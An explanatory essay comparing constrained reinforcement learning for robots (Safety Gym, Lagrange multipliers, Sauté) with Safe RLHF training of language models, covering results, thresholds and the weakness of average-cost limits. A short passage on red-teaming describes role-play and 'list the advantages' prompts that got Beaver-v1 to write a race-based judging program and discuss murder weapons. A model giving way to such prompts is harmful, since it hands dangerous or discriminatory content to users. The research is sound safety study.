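# What carries over from constrained reinforcement learning in robotics to the safety training of language models

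## Constrained reinforcement learning and how it reached language models

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm or risk below a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn more of a single number, the reward. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour and must not exceed a threshold. Researchers developed the method largely on simulated robots. Since 2023 they have also used it to fine-tune language models, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost.

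### A robot and a chatbot

A typical robot example comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the tasks in detail. In one, a small wheeled robot has to drive to a marked spot on the floor, and each time it arrives, a new spot appears somewhere else. The robot can drive through the circular hazard zones scattered across the floor, so training on reward alone gives it no reason to avoid them. At every time step the simulator reports an indicator cost, which is 1 if the robot is inside a zone and 0 if it is not. The robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into motor commands, and training changes that rule. A threshold of 25 would mean that the robot may be in the hazard zones for at most 25 time steps per episode on average, where an episode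 is one run of the simulation from start to reset.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which brought the constrained method to language models, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response declines and mentions the legal risks, while another gives a complete and well-organised answer. The second response is better on helpfulness alone, but the first is better on harmlessness. The policy here is the language model's probability distribution over possible responses. The reward is a score for helpfulness, the cost is a score for harmfulness, and the threshold limits the average cost over many prompts. Neural networks trained on human judgements produce both scores.

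### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Both examples fit one mathematical template, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own threshold. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns in an average episode, C(π) for the total cost it runs up in an average episode, and d for the threshold. The problem is then:

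maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Both quantities are expectations, so a policy can meet the limit while some single episodes go over it. (Stricter kinds of constraint exist.)

The most common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the robot tasks, explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training starts. If trips pay well enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly and accept the fines. In the constrained version, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

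The fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the formula that contains it is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to increase L. The second changes λ by a small step size times the gap C(π) − d, but never takes λ below zero. Suppose the limit d is 25, the robot currently averages 40 unsafe steps per episode, and the step size is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.15, and the next policy update penalizes unsafe steps more heavily. Once the average has dropped to 20, λ falls by 0.05 per update, and the robot can take somewhat more direct routes.

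With λ held fixed, the term λd is a constant that no policy can affect, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, equal at each step to the reward minus λ times the cost. Any algorithm that can maximise a reward can therefore update the policy. Updating the multiplier enforces the limit. While a policy is over the threshold, raising λ lowers L without bound, so a policy that stays over the threshold can never be the solution. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) interprets a high final λ as meaning that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. It also notes that the method recovers the exact optimum only under certain conditions, such as when the problem is linear or convex. Large neural networks do not in general meet those conditions, so in practice alternating the two updates is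 not guaranteed to find the optimum.

### How language models learn from human feedback

A chatbot has no simulator to hand out its reward. The standard substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and this too began with simulated agents. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind, presented an algorithm that infers a goal from people's answers when they are asked which of two behaviours is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, in four steps:

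1. **Supervised model.** Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Human comparisons.** Contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them.
3. **Reward model.** A second network learned to give every response a score, such that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, a lead of two points to 88%.
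4. **Policy training.** The supervised model answered some 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels this time. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

The algorithm in the fourth step was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and it removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a small proportion in one update. Dai and colleagues, who also used PPO, set that proportion at 10%. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, however, and a reward model is only trustworthy on text that resembles what it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a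 KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, the quantity to maximise becomes:

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response that has become twice as likely as under the reference model loses about 0.07 points. This term comes from language-model work and has no counterpart in the CMDP. It matters later because it limits how far training can optimize against a learned score.

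Safe RLHF combines the two methods. Dai and colleagues had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and on labels for whether each response was safe. PPO then maximised reward minus λ times cost, with λ adjusted as in the robot case. If the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, were applied only to the reward, a large λ would make it negligible relative to the cost term. Dai and colleagues therefore subtracted half of the penalty from the reward, added the other half to the cost, and divided the combined signal by 1 + λ. This keeps the penalty's coefficient constant at β/2, while a rising λ shifts weight from helpfulness to harmlessness.

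### Matching terms

Papers on language models describe the same training run in two ways. In the first, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) sets out, each action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far. In the second, the whole response is a single action. The scores fit the second description because they apply to whole responses. In Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models give every token but the last a score of zero, and the last token gets their scores for the entire response.

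| Notion | Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Sensor readings at one time step | The prompt, plus any text generated so far |
| Action | A motor command | The next token, or the whole response |
| Episode | A long run of steps, each affecting the next | One conversation turn: a prompt and a response |
| Reward | A formula that the designer wrote | The reward model's score, once per response |
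| Cost | The simulator's report of a defined event, at every step | The cost model's score, once per response |
| Threshold | Average total cost per episode | Average cost score per response |

Two of these rows match less well than they seem to. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, but in standard RLHF, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the response does not determine the next prompt. Training draws each prompt from a fixed dataset. At the level of whole responses, this removes most of what makes a Markov decision process hard, which is that an early action can cause trouble much later. Safe RLHF covered only single-turn conversations.

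The thresholds also differ in kind. Anyone can count twenty-five unsafe steps in a recording. The cost model in Safe RLHF gives positive scores to responses it classes as harmful and negative scores to harmless ones. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two, but a limit of −3 has no meaning outside that particular network.

### From queues to chatbots

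The theory began outside robotics and language modelling. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) studies a single controller with several objectives, such as reducing delays and losses and increasing throughput. One chapter deals with a single-server queue. Similar problems arise in telecommunication networks, where sending data faster takes more power. If the system is small and its behaviour is fully known, linear programming finds the best policy exactly.

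That approach does not extend to a robot with continuous movements and a neural network for a policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for such robots, using the example of a factory arm that could injure people nearby while it is still learning. The algorithm takes small steps, each chosen to improve reward while keeping an estimate of the cost within the limit, and the paper proves a bound on how far a step can exceed that limit. It also reports tests on simulated walking and running robots.

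Ray and colleagues followed with Safety Gym and proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. On their tasks, the simpler Lagrangian methods stayed within the limits better than Constrained Policy Optimization did. They also addressed an objection that applies directly to language models, which is that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour, because somebody still has to specify the cost and can get it wrong. They replied that the techniques for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They conjectured that a learned prohibition, such as one against hitting people, would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since it applies whatever the robot is building. This argument rests on plausibility and leaves open what happens when the learned cost is itself wrong. OpenAI listed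 combining constrained reinforcement learning with human preferences among its three main open problems.

In October 2023, a group at Peking University released both Safe RLHF and a successor to Safety Gym, presented with a library of 16 constrained algorithms in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Five people worked on both: Jiaming Ji, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun, Juntao (Josef) Dai and Yaodong Yang. The group deliberately applied safe reinforcement learning to language models. Dai and colleagues describe their method as, to their knowledge, the first to integrate safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, and a later revision of the Safety-Gymnasium paper cites Safe RLHF as a case of safe reinforcement learning reducing the toxicity of language models.

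The two fields still share the formulation. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem just as above and trains its agents with PPO and a multiplier. For language models, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the Safe RLHF objective as standard and reuses the Peking group's reward and cost models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the multiplier to steer a language model's choice of responses without changing its weights. Ideas have also begun to move from language models to robotics. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for robots controlled by vision-language models, estimates both reward and cost with a learned model of the world, so a robot's cost can now be a network's estimate, as it is in Safe RLHF.

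In most of the robot research, though, the designer wrote the cost into the simulator, so it was correct by definition. The Lagrangian has the same form wherever C(π) comes from, but some of what researchers learned from using it on robots may not apply equally to language models, because it may have depended on an exact cost, on episodes of many steps, or on other properties that only a simulator has.

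## Two reference experiments: Safety Gym and Safe RLHF

Safety Gym and Safe RLHF applied nearly the same algorithm, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, but Safety Gym used an exact cost and Safe RLHF a learned one. Both experiments are old for the field. Safety Gym dates from 2019, and a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, appeared in 2023. Safe RLHF, also from 2023, fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Meta's LLaMA. Meta had already released Llama 2 by then, and far more capable models have followed.

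### Safety Gym's robots and tasks

Ray and colleagues built their benchmark around three robots. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo walks on four legs, each with two controls at the hip and one at the knee. The tasks are Goal (drive to a series of marked spots), Button (press whichever button is highlighted) and Push (move a box to a series of marked spots). The simulator rewards getting closer as well as success, so the robots do not have to find the goal by luck.

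Besides the hazard zones, the obstacles are small fragile blocks called vases, fixed pillars, and "gremlins", which move around quickly. In the Button tasks, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is for debugging. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many more. Together, these two levels provide 18 constrained environments. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

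The indicator cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. All kinds of unsafe interaction count equally, and a robot that touches a gremlin while inside a hazard zone incurs a cost of 1, not 2. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a threshold of 25 allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps on average.

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. Two of them, PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization, which caps how far the policy may move in one update), trained on reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a multiplier. The fifth was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm that chooses each policy update to stay within the limit. Every policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Policies for Point and Car trained for 10 million time steps, and those for Doggo trained for 100 million. The experiment used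 three random seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment, for a total of 270 training runs.

### The multiplier kept the limit and CPO did not

Scores from different tasks are not directly comparable, so Ray and colleagues expressed everything relative to ordinary PPO. Normalised return is an algorithm's final return divided by PPO's. Normalised violation compares how far each algorithm ended above the threshold d:

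violation = max(0, C(π) − d) / (C(PPO) − d)

A value of 0 means that the policy met the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. Policies below the limit also get 0, so a very safe run cannot cancel out an unsafe one. The averages over the 18 environments were:

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
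| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |

If PPO ends up with 105 unsafe steps per episode on some task, 80 over the limit, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to about 72 unsafe steps and a violation of 0.026 to about 27. CPO removed only around 40% of PPO's excess. The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it, so under their rules CPO's higher return does not make up for its violations.

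Staying safe reduced return more as the environments became more crowded. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.509 at level 1 and 0.153 at level 2. The overall averages are also low because of the Doggo robot, on which PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. With the Point robot alone, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 while staying close to the limit, so simple robots could still do useful work under the constraint.

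Ray and colleagues had reason to call CPO's poor performance surprising. CPO was the more sophisticated method, with a proven bound on how far a step can exceed the limit, and the 2017 paper had found that it enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Joshua Achiam, the 2017 paper's lead author, was also one of two joint first authors on the Safety Gym paper, so the unfavorable result did not come from a rival group.

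Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's constraint violations to approximation error. The proof assumes that CPO finds the best permitted step exactly, but with a neural network CPO has to use simplified versions of the cost and of the distance between policies. If the true cost falls less than predicted, the policy stays over the limit.

The Lagrangian methods also use approximations, but they tolerate the resulting errors better, probably because the multiplier's value carries over from one update to the next. The multiplier keeps growing as long as the measured cost stays above the threshold, whatever the source of the error, so it eventually corrects a consistent underestimate of the required penalty. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so a correction that fell short last time has no direct effect on the size of the next penalty.

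The result does not settle how well CPO works. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings for each class of algorithm by hand, and they warn that better settings may exist. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that had helped shape the cost in the 2017 system. They suspected that their environments were harder than the ones on which CPO had done well.

### What later benchmarks found

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark partly because the Python interface to its physics engine received no more updates after 2021. They kept the original robots, adjusted Point and Car to shake less, and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". New tasks included running under a speed limit and circling inside a boundary. They also added versions with camera input and with several agents, then tested their library of algorithms across 54 environments.

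Ji and colleagues' results only partly support the 2019 finding. On the 20 single-agent navigation tasks for which they list scores, CPO ended over the limit on 12 and PPO-Lagrangian on 6. But TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the lowest violation in 2019, also ended over the limit on 12, though its worst result was 2.8 times the limit, compared with 4.0 times for CPO. The simple multiplier therefore did better than CPO when combined with PPO, but had no clear advantage when combined with TRPO.

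By contrast, CPO stayed within the limit on all six speed-limit tasks, whereas PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on one and TRPO-Lagrangian on two. These tasks involve much less randomness than navigation and resemble the walking and running simulations in the 2017 paper. This fits the suspicion that CPO has trouble with harder environments, not with constraints in general.

Ji and colleagues also compared their own code with other implementations of the same algorithms and found large differences. On the Goal task with the Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian ended at 1.5 times the limit in their library but stayed within the limit in OpenAI's, at 0.77 times. CPO failed more consistently, exceeding the limit in all three codebases on each of the four navigation tasks compared.

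The benchmark is still in use. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested a new algorithm on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and the familiar limit of 25. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), keeps the multiplier and adds an extra correction whenever the policy is over the limit. The correction depends on how strongly the cost reacts to changes in the policy. On the four navigation tasks, the final returns and costs were:

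| Task | CPO: return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return / cost | CSPO: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 22.58 / 26.9 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 23.79 / 23.7 |
| Point, Button | 7.02 / 25.0 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| Car, Goal | 26.67 / 27.4 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
| Car, Button | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.70 / 23.4 |

CPO exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on two. PPO-Lagrangian's overshoots are smaller than the margins of error that Belouadah and colleagues report, while CPO's are larger, though two of them are only about 10% over the limit. The ranking from 2019 therefore holds here, but the gap is smaller. These results should be read with some caution because the nine tasks include neither Doggo nor Push, and because Belouadah and colleagues chose the strength of CSPO's correction separately for navigation and for locomotion.

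Experiments with constrained reinforcement learning on robots fairly consistently show that a multiplier that responds to measured cost can keep average cost close to a set limit, though not on every task or in every implementation.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. It was competent enough to act as an assistant and small enough for them to run the whole procedure. It also gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement. The reward and cost models also had 7 billion parameters each.

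Training went through three rounds, each producing a new model, from Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. For each round, the researchers put together around 5,000 prompts, some harmless and some chosen to provoke unsafe answers. The current model gave three to six responses to each prompt, and crowdworkers labelled and compared them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and a new cost model on these judgements before starting the constrained training.

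Safe RLHF defined harm using a list of 14 categories. Some are obvious, such as terrorism, child abuse and hate speech. Others are much broader, such as controversial political topics and non-violent unethical behaviour, which includes lying. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any category.

About 200 people applied to do this work for Dai and colleagues, and the 70 who stayed had matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time in a test. Even so, these crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons. Agreement was lower still, at 61.65%, when they had to give a single overall preference, which supports the decision to have them rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Safety Gym has no equivalent of this disagreement, since a robot there is either inside a hazard zone or outside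 it.

From the second round on, Dai and colleagues also red-teamed the model, deliberately attacking it to find prompts that made it misbehave. They added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Some of these asked the model to play a role, and others told it to list the advantages of something harmful. Beaver-v1 would not judge government officials by race when a user asked it directly, but it sometimes wrote a Python program that did. In another case, it refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed knives and guns.

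### Harmful responses fell from 53% to 2%

The researchers could not find a test that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they wrote their own. It combined prompts designed for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

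A model could be harmless just by refusing everything, so Dai and colleagues also had people compare the models' answers to the same prompts. They converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

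OpenAI's GPT-4, used as a second judge, gave gains of 244.91 for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues call the two sets of ratings almost consistent. Both sets show a wide improvement in both qualities, but the larger gain is in helpfulness in the human ratings and in harmlessness in GPT-4's.

These are big improvements, and the helpfulness scores are evidence against the suspicion that the model simply learned to refuse. It is much harder to say what caused them. Safety Gym compared PPO with and without a multiplier on the same tasks, so the multiplier is the obvious explanation for the difference. The headline figures for Safe RLHF compare a model before and after three rounds in which a great deal changed:

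| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on imitating Alpaca's training data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Reference model | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |

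Several of these changes could have made the model safer on their own. The red-team prompts targeted weaknesses that the previous model had just shown, and Dai and colleagues credit them with making the models more harmless. From the second round on, a stricter threshold required lower costs. Each round also measured the KL penalty relative to the previous round's model, so the policy could move further from Alpaca-7B in three rounds than a single round would have allowed. The training objective included a separate term that rewarded the model for reproducing Alpaca's original training answers, and the weight on that term fell from 8 to 1, which also made it easier for the model to move away from Alpaca-7B.

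The same problem affects Dai and colleagues' explanation of the third round, in which the model mostly became more helpful while staying about as harmless as before. They attribute this to the multiplier λ, which should fall once a model is safe enough and so give helpfulness more weight. That is plausible, but the data had also changed. By then 83% of the response pairs contained two safe responses, up from 41% in the first round. With so little harm left to penalise, a fixed penalty might have led to a similar shift.

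Isolating the multiplier's effect would require repeating all three rounds with a fixed weight on cost and red-teaming the resulting models just as thoroughly. Dai and colleagues did compare their method with fixed weights in a separate experiment, but the drop from 53.08% to 2.45% comes from the whole procedure. It shows that a pipeline with a constraint can work very well, without showing how much the constraint contributed.

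### The two designs compared

| | Safety Gym | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the cost | The designer, in the simulator's code | Crowdworkers applying 14 categories; a network generalises from their judgements |
| What the limit means | At most 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, on average | An average cost-model score of at most 0, later −3 |
| Who judges the result | The same simulator | Crowdworkers and GPT-4 |
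| Size of the policy | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 7 billion parameters |
| Training data | New random layouts in every episode | About 5,000 prompts per round, with a different mix each time |
| Number of runs | 270 in total, with three seeds per setting | One reported model per round, plus separate comparison runs |

Safety Gym limits the number of unsafe steps, whereas Safe RLHF limits a cost-model score that has no meaning outside its own network. The harmful-response rate of 2.45% was not a target, and no formula connects it to the threshold. Each round of Safe RLHF had its own cost model, so a threshold of −3 may represent different degrees of safety in the second and third rounds. Changing the threshold can make training stricter or more lenient, but someone still has to measure afterwards how safe the model became.

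Safe RLHF evaluates its result better than Safety Gym does. Safety Gym uses the same cost signal for training and testing, so a robot that meets the limit counts as safe even if the signal is a poor measure of safety. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when a cost signal is wrong, which is the central worry with language models. Safe RLHF used human judges, who could in principle have found harmful responses that the cost model had scored as safe. The low final rate of harmful responses suggests that this did not happen often on the test prompts.

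However, that check was not fully independent. The crowdworkers who judged the final models came from the same project that had produced the training labels and worked from the same idea of harm. If the 14 categories leave something out, neither the cost model nor the evaluation would detect it. The researchers also wrote the red-team prompts in the test set to attack Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, before the final round of training. A rate of 2.45% on those prompts therefore gives little idea of how Beaver-v3 would hold up against someone looking for its own weaknesses. Since all training used single-turn conversations, the experiment also does not show what happens when a user keeps pushing over several messages.

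The number of runs affects how far these results can be trusted. In the 2026 tests by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 24.1 on the Button task with the Point robot, with a margin of error of 4.7 in either direction. The cost signal was exact and only the random seed differed between runs, yet the method could have appeared to keep the limit in one group of five runs and exceed it in another. Dai and colleagues report a single model for each round, which is understandable given the price of human labels. A fall from 53% to 2% is far too large to put down to chance, but smaller differences, such as those between one Beaver model and the next or between the multiplier and a well-chosen fixed weight, are harder to trust without repeated runs.

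## What the constraint limits: averages, extremes or every response

Safety Gym and Safe RLHF both limit an average, which can stay under the limit even when a few episodes or responses are very unsafe. Suppose a robot spends 10 steps in the hazard zones in each of 95 episodes, and 200 steps in each of another five. Its average is 19.5 steps per episode, so it meets a limit of 25. The average is probably the right thing to limit if those steps only wear down the tyres, but if they injure people, the five bad episodes matter much more than the other 95.

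### Five kinds of limit

Ray and colleagues limited the average cost in Safety Gym but mentioned three alternatives from earlier work: limits on the chance of a bad outcome, on the average of the worst outcomes, and on the cost in each state separately. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) addresses a stricter kind of constraint, which must hold with probability one. In the table, c is the total cost of one episode or the cost model's score for one response, E is an average and P is a probability. The numbers are examples.

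| Constraint | Formula | Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[c] ≤ d | Episodes average at most 25 unsafe steps | Responses average a score of at most 0 |
| Chance | P(c ≥ k) ≤ δ | At most 1% of episodes reach 100 unsafe steps | At most 1% of responses reach a score of 5 |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR(c) ≤ d | The worst 1% of episodes average at most 25 unsafe steps | The worst 1% of responses average a score of at most 0 |
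| Per-state | E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every state s | In every situation, the expected cost of the next action is within the limit | For every prompt, the possible responses average a score of at most 0 |
| Almost-sure | P(c ≤ d) = 1 | Every episode has at most 25 unsafe steps | Every response to every prompt scores at most 0 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes only. For the worst fraction p of outcomes, the formula is:

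CVaR(c) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, c − ν)] / p }

The minimum occurs where ν is the cost that only a fraction p of outcomes exceed. The second term then adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed ν. For the robot above, the worst 5% of episodes average 200 unsafe steps, so it would fail a CVaR limit of 25 even though its overall average meets that limit.

In the per-state row, a whole response counts as one action, so the prompt is the state. A per-state constraint stops a model from offsetting harmful answers to one prompt with safe answers to another. The model could still occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt, as long as its other answers to that prompt had low enough harm scores. Only the almost-sure constraint rules out these occasional harmful answers.

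### How Safe RLHF came to limit the average

Dai and colleagues began with the strictest version. Their first statement of the problem was to maximise the average reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

where C(x, y) is the cost model's score. They then replaced this with a limit on the average:

E[C(x, y)] + offset ≤ 0

An offset of 3 gives the threshold of −3 from their later rounds. They said they made the change because guaranteeing the safety of every possible response is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. They meant the offset to control how likely harmful responses are.

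A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so training alone cannot make harmful responses impossible, and no one can check every response. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) considered correcting the policy after each update so that it satisfies the strict constraint. They concluded that this could be infeasible because it requires searching an enormous space of responses with a cost function that has no explicit formula.

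An average is much easier to work with because it can be estimated from a batch of sampled responses and put directly into the Lagrangian. The mathematics is also convenient. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which still limits the average in 2026, proves that its problem reduces to finding a single number, the multiplier, and that raising the multiplier never raises the average cost of the ideal policy.

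### Safe responses can make up for harmful ones

If a model's responses to two equally common prompts have costs of −4 and +3, the average cost is −0.5. The model then meets a threshold of 0 even though half of its responses are harmful. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation.

A stricter threshold only partly helps. With costs of −9 and +3, the average is exactly −3, but half of the responses are still harmful. Making the safe response one point safer lowers the average as much as making the harmful one a point less harmful, so the constraint doesn't favor the second change. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the prompt with the safe response made up 80% of the data, the original average would fall from −0.5 to −2.6 with no change in the model's behavior.

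Trained models show the same pattern. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, its average cost on test prompts was −6.92, well below zero, yet the cost model still classed 23% of its responses as harmful. They also started from a model that already met the limit on average but gave harmful responses to nearly half of the prompts. Further training with the average constraint did not make it any safer, as one would expect, because the multiplier shrinks once the constraint holds.

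Robots have some protection against this because the number of unsafe steps cannot be negative. For any non-negative cost, Markov's inequality gives:

P(c ≥ k) ≤ E[c] / k

If episodes average 25 unsafe steps, at most a quarter of them can have 100 or more. If more than a quarter did, the average would exceed 25 even if the other episodes had none.

Signed scores give no such bound, because a sufficiently negative score can offset any number of harmful responses. A real cost model probably has a lowest score in practice, but this helps little. If no response scored below −20, a threshold of −3 would still allow almost 85% of responses to score slightly above zero, provided the rest scored −20. An indicator cost for harmful responses would avoid the problem. Its average is the proportion of harmful responses, so a limit on expected cost would also be a chance constraint. But an indicator cost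 treats a mildly harmful response and a catastrophic one alike.

### Robots have bad episodes too

Markov's inequality is a weak guarantee, since a robot that spends 100 steps in hazard zones in a quarter of its episodes is hardly safe. Sootla and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of costs in several tasks. In one, a car from Safety Gym had to reach a goal next to an unsafe region. The region stayed in the same place and the car started from random positions. The figures come from episodes during training:

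| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with a CVaR constraint | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The 99% quantile is the cost that 99% of episodes do not exceed. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 16.65 unsafe steps per episode, but about one episode in ten had at least 51, and one in a hundred had at least 64.

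Sootla and colleagues set the limit at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so TRPO-Lagrangian hardly had to change anything to meet it. The result is therefore not quite a failure of the multiplier, but it does show that a limit on the average cost guarantees little about single episodes.

The spread probably depends largely on where the car starts, because from some positions the direct route crosses the unsafe region. On a double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that methods with an average constraint favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others. A robot's starting position corresponds to a language model's prompt, so this is also a form of safety compensation. The difference is that a robot's careful episode can't add less than zero to the average.

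Their own method, Sauté (from "safety augmented"), tells the robot how much of its safety budget is left. The budget z starts at the limit d, and each step subtracts that step's cost:

z₀ = d, and then zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − costₜ

(The general version also allows for discounting, which the experiments did not use.) While z is at least zero, the robot earns its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. The policy sees z along with the sensor readings, so a robot with 20 unsafe steps left can cut a corner where one with 2 left has to take a detour. When the researchers removed z from the policy's input in the double-pendulum task, the policy could no longer tell such situations apart. The robot became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task.

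In theory, the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite. Any chance of exceeding it therefore makes the expected penalty infinite, so if some policy has a finite expected penalty, the best policy exceeds the budget with probability zero. The argument also assumes that costs are never negative, so a robot that has exceeded its budget can't get back within it, and checking the budget at every step is equivalent to checking the total.

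A real implementation has to use a finite penalty, which makes the guarantee approximate. In the car task, at most 1% of Sauté's episodes had any unsafe steps. Because the mean across all episodes was 0.22 unsafe steps, those few must have averaged around 22 or more, slightly above the unconstrained average that served as the limit. Sauté therefore did not quite achieve safety with probability one, but it removed nearly all of the bad episodes. Its return was about 3% lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's, a difference well within the reported spread.

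### A budget for a single response

Two of the Sauté researchers, Jun Wang and Haitham Bou Ammar, later helped adapt the method to language models. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Xiaotong Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting system, InferenceGuard. Its state is the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget, and each new token can use up some of the budget.

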